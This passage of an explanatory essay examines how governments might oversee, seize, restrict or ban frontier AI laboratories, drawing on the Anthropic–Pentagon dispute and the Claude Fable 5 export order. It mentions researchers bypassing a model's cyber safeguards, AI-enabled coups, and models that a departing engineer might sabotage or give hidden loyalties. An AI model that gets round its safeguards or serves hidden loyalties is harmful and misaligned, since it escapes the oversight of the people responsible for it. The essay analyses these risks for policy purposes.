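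OpenAI was right about the length of its lead, but its staff were surprised that a Chinese company caught up before any other American one. DeepSeek hadn't kept its work secret, since it had put a preview of R1 online in November 2024. The officials may have relied too much on an American company's view of the competition.

The episode is weaker evidence about the intelligence agencies, because nobody has published what the CIA or NSA told the White House about DeepSeek before January 2025. Analysts may have missed the company, or they may have sent a warning that officials didn't read or believe.

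#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy across the government. Clayton had been director for only two months. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career mainly in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution. The force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

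The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It will also review how the government hears about breaches, hacks and similar incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the Force has no statutory authority. It would therefore need the companies' consent, or another agency's legal powers, to see a laboratory's internal results.

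VOV's *Mỹ cảnh báo nguy cơ gián điệp* reports that the Force first met on 15 October and set up three subcommittees, which deal with monitoring and responding to risks, protecting critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Separately, the president's science advisers, led by the investor David Sacks, are to study the risks of AI.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists misuse of AI by foreign states among the task force's targets. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at the December meeting on the White House accord, the companies also said they would aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027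 to review whether they are keeping to it.

The published plans concern coordination, reporting and protection. They don't mention covert collection on American laboratories or assess how well the agencies watch Chinese ones.

Clayton's public remarks don't reveal much either. When CNN asked him in November whether China had obtained advanced American chips, he said it appeared so from "the facts alleged in the indictment", a public court document. Cybernews' *US intel chief says Americans should be “proud” China gained access* notes that he named no chip models, quantities or buyers. The article also reports that the Justice and Commerce departments confirmed that month that the government had since 2024 been investigating Megaspeed, the cloud company some of whose chips are unaccounted for. An investigation can therefore go on for about two years before officials acknowledge it.

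### Foreign spies in American laboratories

In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which argued that American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. National security officials and data-centre operators had told Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote the report, that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. The report doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the account.

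A court case gives firmer evidence that an insider can take secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Over about a year at Google, he copied thousands of pages about its AI chips and supercomputers while setting up a business in China. Google didn't discover the theft until late 2023.

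A company may not tell the government about a breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed their technology. Executives told employees but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign state. The public learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company thinks it had been there for about two days. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that the room hosts discussions of research, product plans and dealings with government. A recording of those discussions could reveal more about the company's intentions than a stolen model would.

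The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October. According to VOV, he was charged with unlawful eavesdropping, not espionage. Prosecutors say he had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who invited him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. But Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) notes that the court filing contains no claim that the royal told him to plant a listening device. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A court has yet to decide whether he is guilty, and nobody has publicly shown that a foreign service was involved.

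Official warnings have become more direct. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's theft of technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused China-based AI companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models. Distillation requires access to a model but not a break-in, and distilling a released model reveals nothing about a laboratory's unreleased models.

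Unreleased models are at risk mainly from intruders and insiders. RAND, an American research institute, grades AI security on a five-level scale. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level three, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Newsit. That is enough to stop ordinary attacks but leaves them exposed to capable states. Anthropic admits it needs to spend more on protection against such states, while OpenAI says it has many layers of defence and uses AI in some of them.

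This evidence makes it likely that a capable state could learn about an unreleased American model while the public knew nothing of it, as the Soviet Union learned of the atomic bomb. It does not show that this has already happened with a frontier model. No public case proves that a foreign service has stolen a leading laboratory's newest weights, but laboratories may have missed a successful theft, and agencies that know of one may have classified it.

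### How laboratories change when they are watched

A laboratory that expects spies may split its work into compartments, so that each employee knows only what the job requires. OpenAI has done this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on its first reasoning model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. The company had also added fingerprint scanners, kept some systems off the internet and tightened its rules further after DeepSeek's release.

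Dividing a project into compartments limits what one spy can steal, but it probably also makes whistleblowing less likely, because an engineer who sees only part of the project may not realise that it is dangerous. No public study has measured this effect.

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other companies had also tightened staff vetting because of concern about Chinese espionage. Companies that screen by nationality would lose many capable researchers, and those who remain might feel distrusted. Mulligan's account of recruitment suggests a further risk, because a resentful employee is easier for a foreign service to approach.

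AI laboratories are publishing less partly because of commercial competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some research on generative AI for up to six months, mainly to keep its competitive edge. Fear of spies probably also discourages publication, but nobody has separated its effect from that of competition.

Laboratories' ties to the state have grown. OpenAI appointed a former NSA director to its board in June 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Spying only partly explains the change, because the companies wanted the work as well as the protection. Security experts now urge even closer cooperation, because the government holds classified information about what foreign intelligence services can do. Newsit also reports that tighter access controls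 and limits on handling research data could slow model development. A company in a close race might put off the protection it needs for that reason.

Laboratories might move work out of a government's reach, but no frontier laboratory is publicly known to have moved abroad to escape surveillance. Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 for reasons that included access to foreign money and technology. Beijing still reviewed the deal when Meta agreed to buy the company. Chinese companies have also sought to reserve Nvidia-powered computing capacity abroad, according to a Reuters report cited by Cybernews, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to block that route around its chip restrictions. These moves were responses to investment rules and chip controls. A laboratory that moved to escape surveillance would have to bring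 its chips or rent them in the new country, and the new host government, and probably the old one, could notice either.

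## Taking over a private laboratory

Bostrom expected that states might promptly nationalise any promising AI project they found, but a government can also gain a lot of control over a company without owning it. In 2026 the American government put pressure on Anthropic twice. It first used military contracts and failed to get what it wanted. It then used export rules, and Anthropic withdrew its two newest models within hours.

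### Degrees of control

| Form of control | What the state gains | What the company or its people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Work done to the state's order | Freedom to refuse the terms |
| Equity stake | Votes, and perhaps a board seat or a veto | Daily management |
| Compelled priority | First call on products, chips or power | Ownership and most other business |
| Control over releases | A say in who may use a model | Research and most internal use |
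| Secrecy orders | Power to stop publication | Ownership of the work |
| Seizure | The offices, chips and model weights | A claim to compensation, and staff who can resign |
| Single national project | Several laboratories' chips, staff and methods in one place | At most a contractor's role |

The size of an equity stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote mostly with the company's board. In June 2025 it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions although the government owns almost none of the company. A Chinese state fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and received a board seat.

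A national project could leave the companies in place. The American government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, but contractors run them and employ the scientists. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that the United States was more likely to gain control of AI laboratories piece by piece, which it called "soft nationalization", than to buy or seize them.

### The limits of American law

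#### Compelled work

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. The president can also direct scarce materials, services and facilities to defence work. A laboratory might have to supply the army before its other customers, or wait longer for chips.

It is much less clear whether the Act could force a laboratory to drop its rules on how customers use a model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. If the army ordered an existing model without the usual restrictions, officials could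 say they were buying a standard product, and the company could answer that the restrictions are among its regular terms. The company would have a better case if the army wanted a retrained model, since it would never have sold such a model.

The Act doesn't let the president take over a company. The original version contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

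#### Secrecy

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if an agency thinks publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Inventors who violate an order can go to prison for up to two years. Orders can cover work that the government neither paid for nor owns. In 1978, for example, the computer scientist George Davida received one for an encryption device he had developed at a university, though officials withdrew it after he and the university protested.

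The Act depends on patent applications. A laboratory that keeps its best methods as trade secrets files no applications for them, so officials have nothing to examine. The Act would be most useful against a company that wanted to publish, but frontier laboratories already publish little.

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. It classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case when other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

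An AI model's advice on building a nuclear weapon could fall under the Atomic Energy Act, but the methods used to train the model do not. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research secret from the moment it is produced. Such a law would be harder to apply than the Atomic Energy Act, because officials would have to separate dangerous methods from those that thousands of ordinary software companies use.

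#### Seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president authority for the seizure. Congress had earlier rejected a general power to seize factories in labour disputes.

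Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. In his view, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. Seizing a laboratory by decree would probably fall into one of the last two categories. Some older mobilisation laws let the government take over a plant that refuses to fill military orders, but they apply mainly in war or when war is imminent, and Congress wrote them with factories in mind.

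The ruling limits the president, but Congress could still authorise a seizure. The government would then owe the owners fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading laboratory. An American takeover without the company's consent would therefore almost certainly need a public vote in Congress, or an emergency severe enough for judges to let the president act alone.

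### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the company's chief executive, says that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of checks.

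The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude couldn't yet do reliably, and on mass surveillance of Americans, where it thought the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible.

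On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets officials exclude a supplier from military systems. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren objecting that Congress had not passed the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies".

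Amodei refused on 26 February. According to DW, he called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The department formally found Anthropic to be a supply chain risk on 3 March. It did not carry out the threat to compel supply.

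#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled mostly for the company. It found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage. A few days before acting against Anthropic, they had proposed to declare it essential, and they kept negotiating with it afterwards. By the time of the ruling they were also discussing the use of its newer model, Mythos.

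On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that Anthropic could limit what Claude did and that the department reasonably feared losing the model's help during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

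On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in November.

The government could punish Anthropic but couldn't make it agree. The government had other suppliers, so it could do without the company. A government that thought one laboratory had a decisive lead would lose the technology it most wanted by excluding that laboratory, so it would be more tempted to compel the laboratory to cooperate. The courts never had to decide whether the Defense Production Act allows such compulsion.

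The Washington ruling may matter more for other companies than for Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A laboratory that depends on federal business might give in before officials made any threat. The state would then get much of the benefit of owning the laboratory without buying it or needing a vote in Congress.

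Anthropic had little power over the military. The restrictions existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations. Both were offline three days later.

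| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives, and Anthropic withdraws both models within hours |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues over the order |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls, 18 days after imposing them |
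| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again worldwide |

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the order. His letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could transfer either model to another country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

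The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

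Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from the company, and the government has not published the assessment it acted on.

#### The legal authority for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs an export licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases for Lutnick's letter. The first is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018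 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The essay finds that neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries and purposes, but the order applied to nearly all foreigners and named no military use. Someone who uses a model over the internet also probably doesn't receive an export, because they send a question and get an answer while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

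Officials could reply that access gives away some of the technology because it allows distillation. But the essay points out that the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

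Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for his evidence and legal authority. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and who would decide when access could resume (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

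#### What the government gained

Anthropic trained an extra filter to block the method in Amazon's report. It also promised designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release.

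The order gave officials strong control over a commercial product and, through those promises, a better view of future models, but no control over research. Anthropic's staff, except for its foreign employees, could keep using the models to build newer ones. A government that relied on export orders during a takeoff could therefore push the best models out of public sight while work on them continued inside the company.

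### The case for a state project

The best-known prediction of a state project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he forecast that the American government would have some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that the state would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up. His argument runs roughly as follows:

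1. Superintelligence would decide which states hold military power.
2. Private laboratories can't protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service.
3. Decisions about using such a weapon belong to an accountable chain of command, not to a company's executives.
4. As AI improves, officials will come to see this.

Conclusion: the government will take charge of the leading work.

He expected companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts or a joint venture, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

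The evidence on laboratory security supports his second premise, since the leading companies remain vulnerable to capable states. It is less certain that a government would guard the models better, since Los Alamos had Soviet spies and Edward Snowden took his documents from the NSA. The fourth premise has held up only partly. By late 2026 officials were clearly alarmed, but they had responded with export letters, a voluntary accord and a task force without legal powers.

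In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to human-level AI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for what they needed. This would have been closer to a very large subsidy than to a government takeover.

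Another argument for public ownership is accountability. If AI comes to do most of the work in an economy, the owners of a few laboratories could hold more power than an elected government, and regulators would always know less than the companies they oversee. Public ownership would give citizens a claim on the profits and a vote on who is in charge. This argument depends on the quality of the government that takes control, so it is much less convincing where elections or courts are weak.

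#### How much faster could a national project go?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a US national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years if its share of national income were comparable to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. By the end of 2027, such a project could carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The estimate is based on spending and chip supply, and assumes that the project could find enough electricity.

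Merging companies without new spending would help less. Suppose that four equal laboratories pool their chips for one training run, at a time when the largest runs grow fivefold a year. The gain in time is:

log(4) / log(5) ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months

The laboratories would get this gain only once, and they would have to stop using many of those chips to serve customers, losing the income that pays for new ones. But in a moderate takeoff, ten months could be most of the race.

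### The case against

Opponents worry first that a takeover would give the government too much power. A company that controls a very capable AI still faces competitors, courts and a government that can arrest its executives, whereas a government that controls one already has the army and police. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Hadshar and Davidson had earlier concluded, tentatively, that the West shouldn't have a single project to build human-level AI, mainly because of this danger.

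In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow autonomous killing and mass surveillance of citizens, both of which a would-be autocrat would want. If a state laboratory had developed the AI, no company could have refused, and probably no lawsuit would have made the disagreement public. The counter-argument is that Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent anything either, since the department said it had other suppliers.

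A takeover could also slow the work it was meant to speed up. Officials would have to arrange clearances, merge computer systems and settle who was in charge. During a takeoff, the project could lose its lead after even a few months' interruption. A government could avoid much of the delay by leaving the staff, offices and managers in place, but it would have less of the control and security that justified the takeover.

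Rivals would also react. *Superintelligence Strategy* criticises proposals for an American Manhattan Project for AI because such proposals assume that other states would accept a permanent loss of power instead of trying to prevent it. A state project would be harder to pass off as ordinary business, and China might respond with its own crash programme or with sabotage. Aschenbrenner would say that China will race anyway. If he is right, most of this reaction would happen without a takeover, though a takeover might still bring the confrontation forward.

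### Could a state run a laboratory without its staff?

A government can seize chips and model weights, but it can't force researchers to keep working. Employees of AI companies have acted together before to oppose decisions they disagreed with. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor.

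Automated research might remove this obstacle. If AI systems can design and run the experiments, a state could seize the computers and let the researchers go. A simple model shows how much depends on the degree of automation. Suppose that people do a share *h* of the work, AI does the rest, and the two parts follow each other. If three-quarters of the staff leave, the human part takes four times as long:

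time needed = (1 − *h*) + 4*h* = 1 + 3*h*

| Share of the work done by people | Time needed after the departures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 times as long |
| 20% | 1.6 times as long |
| 2% | 1.06 times as long |

The walkout would cripple the project at 80%, but the new managers would hardly notice it at 2%. METR found in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's staff still described the company's models mainly as assistants, so a state that seized a laboratory then would have been much closer to the top of the table.

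The model probably makes seizure look too easy. It treats all employees as interchangeable, but the last 2% of the work may consist of choosing what to research and noticing when an AI's results are wrong. The officials who took over would also have to trust AI systems they hadn't built. A departing engineer might have sabotaged one or trained it to serve someone else, and a seized laboratory would have few people who could check.

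In both American episodes, the government still depended on the developers. In the Pentagon case, the Washington court remarked that the department couldn't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", because a model needs new versions to stay useful and the developer shapes each one. A government that took only the current weights would have the same problem. In the Fable case, Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The Commerce Department lifted that restriction for Mythos four days before it ended the controls, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

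If research does become automated, the threat of a walkout, which is employees' main way of resisting a seizure, will lose its force early in a takeoff. Seizure would then become practical at about the time control of the laboratory mattered most.

### Would a takeover hide the work?

A takeover would give the government more access to the laboratory's work while hiding more of it from almost everyone else. Officials could classify test results, training methods and the models' existence. An employee who told a journalist about a dangerous model could face prison instead of dismissal. State disclosure laws such as California's generally can't bind a federal agency, so the public could also lose the limited information that companies must now publish under those laws.

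The takeover would be hard to hide. A large laboratory's thousands of employees, its investors and its customers would notice a change of owner. If Congress had to authorise a seizure, foreign governments would learn of the plan from the debate. A rival would therefore know that the project existed, though not necessarily how far it had got.

Softer forms of control are easier to conceal. The letter to Anthropic was confidential, and the public learned of it the same evening only because the company announced it. Even without the announcement, people would have asked questions when a popular model disappeared. If the letter had concerned a model that Anthropic used only internally, customers would not have noticed. A government and a willing company could gradually make the laboratory part of a covert state programme through clearances, classified contracts and private letters, none of which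 would look like nationalisation on its own.

Court cases are one of the few ways such arrangements become public. Anthropic's lawsuit made it public that a four-page memorandum contained the government's whole justification for calling the company a risk. But a company that had agreed to cooperate would have no reason to sue, and in a classified case the government could ask judges to exclude evidence as a state secret.

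### Proposed safeguards

Amodei, whose company has the most direct experience, wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model. In an essay published days before the Fable order and quoted by Rozenshtein, he said such decisions should rest on outside assessments and called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Such a law would need to settle the questions in the June letter to Lutnick, including what evidence is enough, whether the company gets a chance to fix the fault, and who can lift an order. Kessler, by contrast, told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

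For a full state project, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules on what officials may ask the AI to do, technical checks for hidden loyalties in the models, and access to the most powerful systems for several independent bodies. Shared access matters because a legislature or court that relied on ordinary software would struggle to oversee an executive using superintelligence. However, it also increases the number of people who could steal or leak the models, which undermines the security Aschenbrenner wants.

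Courts may act too slowly to serve as the main safeguard. The Supreme Court ruled on the steel seizure 55 days after Truman's order. Anthropic waited 177 days after its designation for the California ruling and 206 days for the one in Washington. If AI research were moving at ten times its ordinary pace, 206 days would bring more than five years of ordinary progress. A laboratory's owners might win their case and recover the company only after the government had got what it wanted from the technology. Legislators who want a check on takeovers would have to pass it into law before a takeover begins.

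## Banning, shutting down or sabotaging a project

A government that takes over a laboratory usually wants the work to continue. If a government thinks the work is too dangerous, it has to stop the project. It can order a company on its own soil to stop, but it needs an agreement or a credible threat to stop a project abroad.

### Shutdown orders at home

Governments have more power over the release of a model than over its training. No American federal law gives officials a general power to halt a training run, and the export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline left Anthropic free to continue its research. The Federal Trade Commission can make a company delete a model, but when it did so to the photo-app developer Everalbum in 2021, it was because the company had allegedly misled users about their data. A 1977 law gives the president wide economic powers in a national emergency, but only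 over property and dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. California came closest to regulating training in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers build in a means of complete shutdown before training a large model, but the governor vetoed it.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass 10²⁵ operations. Officials may therefore hear of a large run before it ends, but the Act does not explicitly give them the power to stop it.

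China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service offered to the Chinese public, but they exempt research that a company keeps to itself. Such written limits probably matter less in China than elsewhere, because an informal instruction would probably be enough to halt training at a Chinese laboratory. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling its shares two days before trading was due to start. These powers would not help if the state itself sponsored the project.

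Officials would also have to check that a company obeyed an order to stop training. The same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, so a data centre might look just as busy afterwards. Cutting off its electricity would be more reliable, but customers would lose their service too. If the company had already finished training a dangerous model, officials would have to find every copy of it.

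A domestic order also leaves foreign competitors free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### The proposed international ban

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Their draft sets rules according to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

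| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would forbid training a similar model again, though people could keep using the existing one. The threshold is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and the proposal is meant to err on the side of stopping too early.

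Intelligence agencies and police would first locate the world's existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, power data, inspections and informants. Inspectors at chip factories would track new ones. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. At first they would need regular physical access, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

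The 16-chip limit would still allow some secret training. At 30% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10²⁰ operations a day. They would reach 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin, in under two weeks, and the prohibited level in about 3.4 years.

#### Limits on research

Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, in two and a half years one chip could do work that takes 16 today. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong. They therefore want to ban research that advances general-purpose AI or undermines the monitoring, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

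They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is most persuasive to readers who already expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that would see the ban as doing certain harm to liberty and science to guard against a speculative danger.

Another objection is that the chips would still exist, so a state that openly broke the agreement could resume training quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and their factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the milder plan of leaving the chips intact so that people could keep using present AI, and they rely on other states to act in time. Enforcement under their plan starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to deliberately disrupting the offending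 project.

### Searching for forbidden research

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce limits on research. Twelve deal with declared organisations, five with the use of declared chips and three with the spread of dangerous models and methods. The remaining eight are for covert projects:

| Measure | What it involves | Effect on privacy |
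|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Anonymous reports, rewards, and asylum for informants' families | Small |
| Spying on known targets | Messages, financial records and human sources | Exposes researchers and the people close to them |
| Searching for unknown targets | Similar methods over a much wider field | Exposes many people who have done nothing wrong |
| Interviews | Questions to researchers and officials about their recent work | Moderate, if the questions stay narrow |
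| International search warrants | Searches of buildings, files and computers | Severe for the people searched |
| Orders from leaders | Public instructions to refuse and report secret work | Almost none |
| Lie detection | Tests of researchers and officials | Severe for innocent people who fail |
| Sting operations | Undercover offers of illegal work or requests for chips | Exposes people to deception by the state |

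Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to repress opponents or legitimate science, and calls whistleblowing minimally invasive. The other entries in the last column follow from how each measure works.

Several of the measures have precedents. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so a legal power to inspect may not be enough if governments fear the political consequences.

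Lie detectors would be a poor way to screen all AI researchers. Suppose that 30 of 30,000 researchers work on a secret project, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 24 guilty people and 2,997 innocent ones. Investigators would have to look into about 125 innocent researchers for every guilty one, and the other six guilty people would pass.

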